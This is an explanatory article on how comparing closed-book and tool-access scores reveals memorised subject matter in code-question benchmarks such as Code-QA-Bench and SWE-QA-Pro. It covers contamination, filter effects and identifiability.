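# Comparing closed-book and tool-access scores to detect memorised subject matter in AI benchmarks

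## What the comparison is meant to reveal

A language model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from material it reads while answering. Comparing closed-book and tool-access scores is a way to separate the two. Researchers give one model the same questions twice, first without tools and then with tools for searching and reading the source material, and compare the scores. Several tests from 2026 apply the method to software projects because language model developers train heavily on public code.

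*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a typical question: "Why does the ORM use lazy evaluation for querysets?" It concerns Django, a popular framework for building websites in the programming language Python. Django's ORM, or object-relational mapper, lets a programmer fetch database records by writing Python instead of database commands, and a queryset is the object that represents one such request. Django's *QuerySet API reference* explains that a program can build a queryset, filter it and pass it around without querying the database. Evaluation is "lazy" because the query runs only when something needs the results.

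Closed-book and tool-access marks alone do not show whether a model learned Django in training or can read code it did not know. Asked why Django's querysets are lazy, a current model working from memory will probably reply that laziness lets a programmer add one filter after another and still send a single query, and that it saves the database some work if the program never uses the results. That is a good answer, and the model may have learned Django in training. Suppose the same model then gets Django's files and a search tool, finds the class that defines querysets, and gives a new answer that names the file and the method that finally runs the query. If the mark barely changes, the model may have known Django all along, and if the mark jumps, the model may be able to read code it did not know.

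### The parts of the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that results for different models are comparable. Here the questions are about a repository, which contains a software project's code, the comments programmers leave in it, and usually its documentation. Projects change daily, so benchmark makers use one recorded version of each repository. The version of Django in Code-QA-Bench has 2,894 Python files.

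The closed-book score is what a model gets when it sees only the question. The tool-access score is what the same model gets when it can search and read the repository. The gap is the difference:

gap = tool-access score − closed-book score

On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with 0.70 from memory and 0.80 with the repository has a gap of 0.10.

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a repository by itself. An agent is a model running in a loop with software that carries out its requests. For example, the model writes a request to search for a word, and the software runs the search and sends back the matches. The model then writes another request, such as to open a file, and the loop continues until it writes an answer. Zhang and colleagues provide three read-only tools, for listing a directory, searching the code and reading a file. Their agents work either in the full repository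 (the documented condition) or in a copy without comments and documentation (the code-only condition).

Scoring is harder than on a multiple-choice test because a good answer to the queryset question is a paragraph, which can be worded in many ways. Code-QA-Bench therefore provides a reference answer and a list of points that an answer should cover, and a second language model, the judge, marks each answer against them. Another Django question in the benchmark is why the developers split `ogrinspect`, a utility that writes database definitions from geographic data files, into a public function and a private generator, a function that produces its output one piece at a time. The required points include that Django's command-line tool calls the private function directly so that it can append its own lines, and that the tool inspects the function's parameters to decide which options to pass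 on.

Both of these questions ask for design rationale, the reasons for which developers chose one design over another.

A model's training data contains nothing from after its training cutoff date. So a model cannot have memorised a feature that Django's developers added after that date, though it may guess at it.

### Contamination, memorisation and general knowledge

A model can do well from memory for quite different reasons, and people who write about benchmarks often run them together.

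Question contamination means that the benchmark's own questions or answers were in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real bug report or feature request, along with the repository from before the developers addressed it, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. When OpenAI's automated interrogator gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of one Django task, the model produced specifics of the task description and the complete fix, including line numbers. OpenAI compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam.

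Subject-matter memorisation means that the model learned the material a question is about, whether or not it ever saw the question. In an example from the same investigation, the tests for another Django task depend on a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This knowledge of Django's release history would help with any question about the feature, including one not yet written.

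General knowledge is what a model can infer about a project from common software practice, without having learned that project. Most of the closed-book answer about querysets could come from general knowledge. A programmer who has never seen Django but knows that database queries are slow can work out why one would postpone them, since lazy evaluation serves much the same purpose everywhere. General knowledge is less helpful for the `ogrinspect` question. It suggests reasons for splitting off a generator, but it doesn't include the fact that Django's command-line tool inspects the parameters of this particular function.

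Memorised subject matter cannot always be separated from memorised benchmark answers. SWE-bench takes its tasks and solutions from the projects' own histories, so a model trained on Django's history has also seen the answers to the Django tasks. Gemini may have learned that fix from a copy of the benchmark or from Django itself, and the source cannot be determined from the recitation alone.

The literature uses these terms even more loosely. OpenAI counts the release-notes case as contamination. Zhang and colleagues label what their closed-book condition measures "Memorization / prior knowledge". *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leakage of information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example. It excludes a model's grasp of language and its practice at the type of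 task, but includes a different summary of the same book if the test is to summarise that book. By that standard, an old help page on lazy querysets might contaminate the queryset question, even though its writers had no test in mind. The narrower terms are more useful here because the remedies differ. Keeping the questions secret prevents question contamination, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning Django.

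### New questions about old projects

Suppose someone wrote the queryset question yesterday. No model would have seen it, and a search of the training data for its wording would find nothing. But its subject has been public for most of Django's life. A roughly eighteen-year-old ticket in Django's issue tracker discusses users who misunderstood when Django runs a queryset's database query. The person who opened it worried that newcomers would think Django's queries were inefficient when the opposite was true, and proposed an FAQ entry. A reply links to a section of the documentation whose URL ends in "querysets-are-lazy". A model trained on that ticket has seen that querysets are lazy and much of the reason why.

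Developers usually check for contamination by looking for long runs of words that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. This check would miss memorised subject matter, because there is no leaked test item to find. Even for question contamination, Palavalli and colleagues note that such searches are expensive, need access to the training data, and generally find leaked test items only when several sit close together.

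Palavalli and colleagues trained some copies of GPT-2 Large further on test examples from several datasets, and others on an equal number of different examples from the same datasets. The second group often did as well on the test as the first, which shows that a model can get much of the benefit of contamination without seeing any test questions. However, GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and the substitute examples resembled the test in kind but did not necessarily cover the same facts, so the experiment is quite different from memorising a repository.

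Using questions written after a model's training cutoff only partly solves the problem of memorisation. The questions are new to the model, but it may already know the code they ask about if that code predates the cutoff. Dates can rule out memorised subject matter only when the material the questions cover is also newer than the cutoff.

Memorisation matters here because the benchmarks are mostly meant to measure whether a model can navigate a codebase, not what it knows about Django. People who rely on the scores often have private code that no model has trained on. A high score on Django may reflect skill at reading unfamiliar code or memory of Django itself. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) worried that popular repositories make the two hard to tell apart, so they built *SWE-QA-Pro* from little-known projects.

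Recent evidence indicates that familiarity raises scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed the projects' own files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions and rewrote the code near each bug, all without changing what the programs do. The share of tasks that agents solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. The same disguise did not lower the success rate on tasks that arose after the models' release, although the agents had to work harder. The disguise itself therefore does not seem to make a task much more difficult.

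The fall may reflect lost access to remembered fixes as well as to remembered code. In a separate exercise, Chen and colleagues had human experts probe the models' memory of SWE-bench Verified, and the experts found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks for every model. The same disguise also lowered answer quality by up to 4.64 points on SWE-QA, a set of questions about repositories that involve no bug fixing, and the agents took 18% to 43% more steps on it.

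### Two older tests

The comparison has two ancestors, and their authors wanted different things from it.

The term "closed-book" comes from a 2020 Google paper by Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. Question-answering systems of the time usually looked things up in a collection of documents, which the paper likened to an open-book exam. The researchers gave their model, T5, only the question, as in a closed-book exam, to find out how much knowledge it had stored in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the smallest version (220 million parameters) got 29.1% right and an 11-billion-parameter version got 50.1%. Roberts and colleagues regarded this as an achievement, because the model was supposed to remember things. But it was unclear what the score measured. Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021),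 in *PAQ*, pointed to evidence that closed-book models mostly memorised the question-answer pairs in their training sets and could struggle with questions that did not overlap with them.

The other source of the comparison was an audit of benchmarks, Kaushik and Lipton's (2018) *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* In a reading-comprehension test, a model gets a passage and a question about it, and presumably needs both. Kaushik and Lipton checked this by replacing the passages with useless ones. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads twenty sentences of a story and picks the word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one type of model got 55.7% right without the story and 52.5% with it. For prepositions, the figures were 56.9% and 55.2%. The sentence around the gap was often enough to pick a plausible verb or preposition, so these results had little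 to do with remembering the books.

SQuAD, a large set of questions on short passages, came out far better. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, the model scored 79.1 with the passage and 4.0 without it. Kaushik and Lipton attribute this to the format. The model had to answer by marking a stretch of the passage, so it had almost no way to answer without one. The low score therefore doesn't show what a model might have stored.

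Later models write their own answers and can answer some SQuAD questions from memory. In 2021, *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* reported that BART, a model of T5's generation, still struggled to do this. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) gives closed-book accuracies on SQuAD from 11.2% for a model with 135 million parameters to 39.7% for one with 3 billion. Models trained on anonymised text stayed below 2% on the same questions, so guessing from hints in the wording probably explains little of the ordinary models' accuracy.

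Some direct evidence also supports the comparison's premise that the gap shrinks as a model's memory grows. *NanoKnow* (2026) examines a family of small models whose training text can be inspected to see whether it contains the answer to a question. The models did better on questions whose answers appeared in that text. Larger models answered more questions correctly from memory, and on average a relevant passage improved their results by a smaller proportion. However, these were short factual questions, and the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, whereas an agent working in a repository of several thousand files has to find the right file itself.

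## How the two scores are obtained and used

Code-QA-Bench (Zhang et al.) uses closed-book scores to measure how much models already know about famous projects. SWE-QA-Pro (Lyu et al.) uses them to remove questions that models can answer from memory. Removing these questions widens the gap between closed-book and tool-access scores even if no model has become better at reading code, so the gap means something different in each benchmark.

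### How Code-QA-Bench makes its questions

Zhang and colleagues published Code-QA-Bench in May 2026. It covers ten well-known Python projects, including Django, the testing tool pytest and the plotting library Matplotlib. Language models write all the questions, working backwards from the answers.

A passage from a project's documentation sets the topic. Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent with the three read-only tools, looks for the code that the passage is about. It must go at least one level deeper than the code it finds first, for instance by reading a function that this code calls. It then writes an answer containing facts missing from the passage and lists at least three specific facts that it verified in the code.

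Next, a model acting as auditor receives the answer and the files it cites, stripped of comments and documentation. The auditor keeps claims that a reader could verify from the remaining code, such as which function calls which. It rewrites claims that the code supports only in part, and deletes claims that the code doesn't support, such as a reason given only in a comment.

An agent writes the question only after the answer has been audited. It reads the answer and produces one short question of the kind a curious developer might ask a colleague, without file names or line numbers. It also writes the list of required points. For example, one question is about what happens in pytest when clean-up steps fail after a test. The required points are that pytest runs all the steps even if some fail, runs them in last-in, first-out order, and collects the errors into a group.

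This order is meant to ensure that every question has an answer in the code. A model that wrote its question first could easily write one that the code doesn't answer. The choice of topics may favour memory, though, because developers have already explained these topics in public. A model's training data is therefore more likely to cover them than an arbitrary part of the code. Requiring answers to go beyond the passage should partly offset this.

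The benchmark has 528 of these code-derivable tasks, with equal numbers of "what", "why", "where" and "how" questions. Another 100 tasks are documentation-dependent, meaning their reference answers include information found only in the documentation.

### Three conditions and one score

To prepare the code-only condition, software deletes all comments, README files, documentation folders and docstrings (the explanatory text that Python programmers put inside functions and classes). It keeps names, import statements, type annotations and any text that the program itself uses. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' appendix, the software removes a sentence saying that the function `calculate_distance` computes the Euclidean distance between two points. The name and the arithmetic remain, so an agent loses little information. In another, the method `get_help_text` contains only a docstring,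 so after the removal an agent is left with just the name.

Descriptive names explain a good deal about code, so the code-only condition still includes a form of documentation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave an experiment with meaningless names for future work. Chen and colleagues have since run a similar experiment on the SWE-QA questions. Of the changes they made to disguise the material, renaming a project's own files, classes and functions lowered answer quality the most, while rewording the task descriptions made almost no difference.

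Each model answers every question in the closed-book, code-only and documented conditions. With the repository, it has up to 60 turns to search and read before it must answer. The judge, GPT-5.4, then gives the answer 0 to 5 points each for accuracy (whether its claims are correct), completeness (whether it covers the required points) and specificity (whether it refers to particular files and functions). The score is the sum of the points as a share of the maximum:

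score = (accuracy + completeness + specificity) / 15

Suppose a model's closed-book answer gets 3, 2 and 3 points, for a score of 8/15, or 0.53. If the same model gets 4, 4 and 5 points with access to the repository, it scores 13/15, or 0.87, and the gap is 5/15, or 0.33. Specificity makes up a third of the total, and a model that cannot see the files is at a disadvantage on that criterion.

### What the four models scored

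The two tool-access conditions give two possible gaps. The tables below use the code-only condition for the gap, as Zhang and colleagues do when they report the gain from access to code.

Scores on the 528 code-derivable tasks:

| Model | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented | Gap (code-only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.450 |
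| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.359 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.290 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.357 |

Scores on the 100 documentation-dependent tasks:

| Model | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented | Gap (code-only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.682 | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.191 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.557 | 0.867 | 0.928 | 0.310 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.639 | 0.859 | 0.950 | 0.220 |
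| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.636 | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.204 |
| Mean | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.231 |

The headline result of Code-QA-Bench is that access to code adds 0.23 to the mean score, but this figure covers only the 100 documentation-dependent tasks, where the mean rises from 0.629 closed-book to 0.860 with code. On the 528 code-derivable tasks, the gain is 0.357 (from 0.500 to 0.857), and over all 628 tasks it would be about 0.34. Zhang and colleagues compare the 0.23 with the 0.071 that documentation adds on the same 100 tasks, which is a fair comparison. But a reader who takes 0.23 as the result for the whole benchmark will overestimate how well models did from memory, relative to their scores with code, on most of the tasks. The mean closed-book score is 73% of the code-only score on the 100 tasks and 58% on the 528.

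The two sets have almost identical code-only means and differ mainly in their closed-book scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models recall implementation details less easily than material found in documentation, such as usage patterns and design rationale. That material may also be easier to guess. The closed-book means are 0.129 apart, which is too large a difference to be explained by the smaller sample. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a model's closed-book score extends about 0.04 either way.

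On the code-derivable tasks, documentation makes almost no difference on average. This is largely by design, because the auditor has already deleted claims the code could not support. The result is still a useful check on the auditor, since documentation would have helped more if the auditor had missed many claims that depended on it.

The comparison is most informative for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With access to the code, they score 0.891 and 0.892 on the code-derivable tasks, so they read code about equally well. From memory, Claude scores 0.560 and DeepSeek 0.442, a difference that a test with tools alone would have missed. The cause of this difference is less clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute Claude's lead partly to a large training corpus and partly to Claude having written the reference answers. Even without the files, a model may well match an answer more easily if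 another copy of itself wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues also use closed-book scores to check individual tasks, flagging those with high scores as "potentially contaminated". The questions were new when the models answered them, so a flag is more likely to reflect subject-matter memorisation or general knowledge than question contamination. Few closed-book scores are high; depending on the model, 87% to 97% are below 0.70.

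No human has validated the tasks or the marks. Zhang and colleagues plan a human evaluation and list its absence as a limitation, along with their reliance on a single judge. Their automatic fact-check passed 38.4% of the reference answers outright. The other 61.6% received a warning for minor discrepancies and stayed in the benchmark, which excludes only answers that fail the check. The confidence intervals show how much the averages would vary with a different sample of tasks. They assume that the judge and the reference answers are sound, so they do not account for errors in either.

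### Newer models

All four models have successors, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published closed-book scores for the successors on Code-QA-Bench. *RepoEviAgent* (2026) tests some more recent models, all with the same tools, on 334 new tasks about repositories. GLM-5.3 passed 76.35% of the tasks and Gemini-3.8-Flash passed 24.85%. These tool-access scores alone can't show how much any of the models remembered.

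In materials science, *MagTrace* (2026) tests whether models can trace what the scientific literature has established about the magnetic order of materials, and it reports scores with and without access to that literature. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.805 from memory and 0.831 as a full agent. The uncertainty interval for this gap of 0.026 includes zero, as does the interval for Claude Fable 5.1's gap. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored clearly higher as agents than from memory. For some materials, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could recall the propagation vector, which describes how a magnetic pattern repeats through a crystal, but Sonnet 5 could not.

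The gap of 0.026 on magnetism papers is weak evidence of how large the gap is on Django, which is code. But it does make it risky to assume that the closed-book scores in the tables hold for the models people use today. The mean of 0.500 is for four models from the first half of 2026, and their successors may have learned more about the same ten projects.

### The complaint about SWE-QA

The second use of closed-book scores came from dissatisfaction with an earlier benchmark, *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which asked 576 questions about twelve popular Python repositories. Peng, Shi and colleagues ran six models both from memory and as agents. A judge gave each answer up to ten points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, for a maximum of 50.

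Lyu and colleagues describe the gap on existing benchmarks, SWE-QA in particular, as often marginal. This is fair for four of the six models, which gained between 2.26 and 3.46 points. GPT-4o, for example, went from 36.08 to 39.54. But DeepSeek V3 gained 8.32 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 9.64, going from 38.18 to 47.82. Peng and colleagues, however, read the same results as evidence that models do poorly without the repository.

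SWE-QA, unlike Code-QA-Bench, includes a check by human raters. Three professional software engineers, none of them an author, rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to 144 of the questions without knowing how the model had produced them. Their average rating was 34.92 for the closed-book answers and 45.51 for the agent's answers. This gap of 10.59 is close to the judge's 9.64, so the improvement the judge found is probably real. In a later version of the benchmark, with 720 questions and a 100-point scale, human raters gave GPT-5.1 66.43 from memory and 82.33 with the better of two agents.

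### How SWE-QA-Pro filters its questions

Lyu and colleagues published SWE-QA-Pro in March 2026. Besides choosing little-known projects, they removed questions that models answered well from memory.

Lyu and colleagues began with about 1.69 million issues (bug reports, requests and questions) from 3,468 repositories. Software grouped the issues by meaning, and people tidied the groups into 48 topics. The researchers then selected 26 repositories that together cover all the topics. For each question, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was given 20 real issues on one topic from one repository, explored the code, and wrote a new question and a reference answer. Human annotators also explored the code, wrote their own answers and compared them with Claude Code's, and an expert settled the remaining differences. The benchmark has 260 questions.

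Some of the 26 repositories are well known. They include the plotting library seaborn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the data library xarray, all three of which are also among the ten famous projects in Code-QA-Bench. The image library Pillow and the video downloader yt-dlp are on the list too, and both have many users. The benchmark therefore depends on its filter as well as on the choice of projects.

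For the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the candidate questions without the repository. A judge compared their answers with Claude Code's reference answers and scored them on the same five qualities as in SWE-QA. Lyu and colleagues averaged each model's total for a question over several runs. Because some models score higher than others across the board, they then standardised the totals:

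z = (the model's score on the question − its mean score) / the standard deviation of its scores

A z of +1 means that the model did one standard deviation better on this question than it usually does. The difficulty of a question is the average of the three z values with the sign reversed:

difficulty = −(z for GPT-4o + z for Claude Sonnet 4.5 + z for Gemini 2.5 Pro) / 3

If the three values for a question are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, its difficulty is −1.0. The models all answer it rather well from memory, so the filter drops it. It keeps questions with high difficulty.

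This measure is relative. Each model's z values average zero over the candidate questions, so the average difficulty is also zero, however much the models know. Even if all three models had memorised the 26 repositories, the questions they answered least well would still be rated difficult. The filter makes the benchmark harder to answer from memory than the candidate pool, but a question it keeps may still be answerable from memory.

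On the questions that remained, the five proprietary models scored as follows, out of 50:

| Model | Part of the filter | Closed-book | Tool-access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 28.74 | 38.47 | 9.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 27.69 | 40.67 | 12.98 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 27.55 | 38.69 | 11.14 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 26.58 | 33.08 | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 25.48 | 39.46 | 13.98 |

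In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Lyu and colleagues highlight the gap of about 13 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and take it to confirm that agents need to explore the code. The closed-book totals are less impressive than they look, because the lowest possible total is 5 and fluent, relevant answers earn most of the points for relevance and clarity even when they are wrong. Among four open-weight models, the gap ranged from −0.59 to 11.86 points, partly because some of them use tools badly.

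GPT-4o is the only model with scores on both the original SWE-QA and SWE-QA-Pro. Its gap was 3.46 points on SWE-QA and 6.50 on SWE-QA-Pro, where its closed-book score was 9.50 points lower and its tool-access score 6.46 points lower. These totals don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the other changes. SWE-QA-Pro also has different repositories, a different agent and a stricter judge, and it requires answers to cite file paths and line numbers, which is hard to do without the files.

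### Why filtering widens the gap

Lyu and colleagues also see the large gap as a sign that their filter was effective. In one sense it could hardly have turned out otherwise. Removing questions changes the gap by a simple rule:

increase in the gap = fall in the mean closed-book score − fall in the mean tool-access score

The filter drops questions based on closed-book scores, so the closed-book scores of the models used in the filter are almost certain to fall. Tool-access scores usually fall less because the filter does not use them, though questions that are hard to answer from memory may also be somewhat harder with tools.

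In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions, a model working from memory scores 24 on half of the questions and 32 on the other half, for a closed-book mean of 28. With tools it scores 38 on every question, so the gap between the two means is 10. Removing the 100 questions on which it scored 32 from memory lowers the closed-book mean to 24 and widens the gap to 14, although the model's ability to read code hasn't changed.

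Whether the larger gap is misleading depends on why the model scored 32 on those questions. If it knew the answers, the filter correctly removed those questions, and 14 is a fair estimate of the gap on the rest. The score could also have been luck. Suppose the model would average 28 on every question over many attempts, but in this attempt chance raised its score by four points on half of the questions and lowered it by four on the others. The filter has then removed the lucky half. If the model tries the remaining questions again, it will average about 28, and the gap will return to 10. This effect is called regression to the mean.

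In practice, scores reflect luck as well as knowledge. Lyu and colleagues reduced the luck by averaging over several runs and three models. This works well for variation in how strictly a judge grades, but less well for lucky guesses. For example, a model may assume that a project keeps its settings in a certain kind of file, because most projects do, and happen to be right. It will probably make the same assumption in every run, and the other two models may share it. The filter then removes that question but keeps one about a project with unusual conventions, on which all three models guess wrong.

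Some of this selection effect should be specific to the models in the filter, because questions were dropped when those models answered them well. If the effect is large, models outside the filter should do better from memory on the remaining questions than comparable models in it.

The closed-book totals slightly support this. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, which weren't used in the filter, scored 28.74 and 27.55, an average of 28.15. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were, scored 26.58, 27.69 and 25.48, an average of 26.58. But Claude scored higher than DeepSeek, so the difference comes mostly from GPT-4.1, which may know more than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Five models are also too few to settle the matter, since two picked at random would rank as high as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, or higher, one time in five. The four open-weight models weren't used in the filter either, and they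 average 26.07, but they are weaker models and might have scored low on any set of questions.

A better test would use one group of models to filter the questions and another to measure the gap between closed-book and tool-access scores, and would report both groups' scores before and after filtering. The drop in the second group's closed-book score would show how much of the effect carries over to models that did not influence which questions were removed.

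### Stricter filters, and how they age

Other benchmark makers have applied closed-book filters outside software, and some are much stricter. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tests whether models find the version of French tax law that was in force on a given date. All eleven models in the evaluation first tried each question four times without the law or the web, and a question was removed if any of them gave the right value even once. All eleven therefore have a closed-book score of about zero on the remaining questions, at least in those attempts, so the gap between the two scores would add no information to the tool-access score.

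The same benchmark has a second, text-based filter that uses no model and drops questions whose answer still appears word for word in the current version of the law. One of the test conditions gives the models only the current version, which does not contain the answer to 208 of the 209 final questions. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* states that this condition fails "partly by construction". The gap on SWE-QA-Pro needs a similar caveat.

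A filter can also change the gap in the opposite direction. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) contains questions that require looking things up in a large collection of documents. It first removed questions that leading models could answer from memory, and found that the models had memorised a surprising range of historical financial statistics. It then ran two strong agents on the remaining 246 questions and set aside every question that both got right, which left 133. The first step lowers closed-book scores, and the second lowers the tool-access scores of those two agents.

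Even a strict filter is only valid for the models it was run with. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer from memory some of the questions that earlier models could not. The SWE-QA-Pro filter used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all older than those two. A developer who wants to know whether its questions still require a current model to read the code has to rerun the closed-book condition with that model.

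## What the two scores can and cannot establish

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 benchmark questions correctly without tools and 90 with them, giving a closed-book score of 0.5 and a tool-access score of 0.9. The model may have memorised the answers to half of the questions, but the scores could be the same if it had memorised nothing and was good at guessing.

### Three unknowns and two scores

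Some simple algebra shows why. Assume that every answer is either right or wrong, and that three quantities determine the scores:

- m is the share of questions whose answers the model recalls from training.
- g is the chance that it answers correctly without tools when it doesn't recall the answer, through general knowledge, hints in the wording or luck.
- t is the chance that it answers correctly with tools when it doesn't recall the answer.

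If the model never loses a recalled answer while using tools, then:

closed-book score: C = m + (1 − m)g

tool-access score: T = m + (1 − m)t

gap: T − C = (1 − m)(t − g)

Models lose some recalled answers, for example when a tool returns a wrong one. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) found this with small models. Assuming that models lose none keeps the algebra simple.

The scores 0.5 and 0.9 fit all of these combinations, and many others:

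| m (recalled) | g (right without recall or tools) | t (right with tools, without recall) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

If m, the share of answers the model recalls, is 0.375, the model recalls 37.5 answers per 100 questions. Guessing a fifth of the other 62.5 correctly adds 12.5, for a closed-book score of 50%. Getting 84% of them right with tools adds 52.5, for a tool-access score of 90%. A model with m = 0 could get the same scores by working out half of the answers from general knowledge and getting 90% right with tools. The two scores can't determine m because the model's success rates on questions it doesn't recall, with and without tools, are also unknown. Even an exact value for m would not separate question contamination from subject-matter memorisation, because m includes answers learned from the benchmark itself as well as from the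 repository.

Still, m can't be larger than C, so the model recalled at most half of the answers. Rearranging the second equation gives t = (T − m)/(1 − m), which puts t between 0.8 and 0.9. The comparison is therefore much more informative about how well the model finds answers it doesn't remember than about how much it remembers.

An outside estimate of g, for instance from questions about similar code written after the training cutoff, would settle the matter:

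m = (C − g)/(1 − g)

If g is 0.2, m is 0.375. If g could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, m could be anything from 0.44 down to 0.29.

Perception researchers use the same formula to correct for lucky guesses. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* sets the guessing rate at one divided by the number of choices. Language models guess better than that. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multiple-choice benchmark with images, models scored 51.47% without the images, while random choice would give 25.92%. Putting the random rate into the formula gives m = 0.34, but *VMMU* attributes the score to eliminating options, domain knowledge and chance, and rules out contamination. Questions about repositories are open-ended, so they have no random rate to put into the formula.

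Psychologists call this a problem of identifiability. A model is identifiable if the data lead to only one set of values for its unknowns. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) examines two models of why people tend to believe statements they have seen before. Both combine knowledge, guessing and how easily people process a familiar statement. The researchers who devised them varied whether statements were well known, repeated and true, which gave eight response rates for five unknowns. Even with further experiments, Schmidt and Heck could not reject the less favoured model if people's knowledge differed between true and false statements.

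Similar work on language models has the same difficulty. In *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, Radha and Goktas (2025) divided GPT-4o-mini's behaviour into memorisation, reasoning and guessing by varying the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. They describe this division as "not unique".

### Answers that are partly right

The algebra fits Code-QA-Bench only loosely, because its judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. A mean of 0.5 could come from perfect answers to half of the questions or from half-right answers to all of them. The closed-book scores are closer to the second pattern. At most 13% of any model's answers reached 0.70, so no more than that could be complete or nearly complete recall. Claude Opus 4.6 still averaged 0.560 on the code-derivable tasks, mostly from partly right answers.

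A single answer can also mix recall and inference. A model asked about `ogrinspect` might remember that Django's command-line tool calls the private function and guess the reason, so its answer wouldn't belong wholly to m or to g. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* makes a related objection to corrections for guessing in perception research, which assume that a person has either fully processed a target or not processed it at all.

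The scoring criteria make the equations fit even less well. On the 100 documentation-dependent tasks, both models' closed-book answers earned more points for specificity, such as naming particular files and functions, than for accuracy. Claude averaged 4.05 out of 5 for specificity and 3.05 for accuracy, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 3.54 and 2.43. The equations are still a useful rough guide if m stands for the share of points that come from recall, but values calculated from graded scores are not counts of memorised answers.

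### A third measurement

Researchers who test models on images tried to solve the problem in 2024 by adding a third score. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen because they seemed to require the image. It also introduced two measures:

multi-modal gain = S_v − S_wv

multi-modal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

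S_v is a model's score with the images and S_wv is its score without them, so the gain corresponds to the gap. S_t is the score of the underlying language model before any training on images. That model may contain a lot of knowledge about the world, but it has not been trained on the data later used to teach it about images. If the finished model scores higher without the images than the underlying model does, the measure counts the difference as leakage from that later training.

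On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without them. Its underlying language model scored 25.7%. The gain from images is 1.2 points, and the leakage, the difference between Sphinx-X-MoE's score without images and the underlying model's score, is 17.9 points. The small gain alone could mean that the questions were easy to answer from general knowledge, but the underlying model's low score makes that less likely.

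The leakage measure can be badly wrong when a model declines to guess. On MMStar, Monkey-Chat had a leakage of 17.6 points, the highest of any model. Yet it scored about 24.8% without images, close to the 24.6% expected from random choice. Its leakage was high because its underlying model scored only 7.2%, far below chance. The underlying model probably scored so low because it often refused to answer or didn't give a usable option. The MMStar paper suggests that the smallest language model in its tests did best because it refused least often. So the measure may have counted a greater willingness to guess as leaked data.

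The difference between S_wv and S_t misses anything the underlying model had already memorised, since this raises both scores. Training on images may also teach a model general skills, such as following the answer format, that improve its image-free score (S_wv) without any leak.

*Divide, Conquer and Combine* (2024) reused both formulas for a benchmark of high-resolution images. *MMGist* (2026) tested five newer models on older image benchmarks, giving them only the text. The models scored 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams. *MMGist* attributes such scores mainly to clues in the wording and to world knowledge, which the equations include in g. For Django, the counterpart of the underlying language model would be a copy of Claude trained on everything except Django, which would be extremely expensive to make.

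### The closed-book level and the gap

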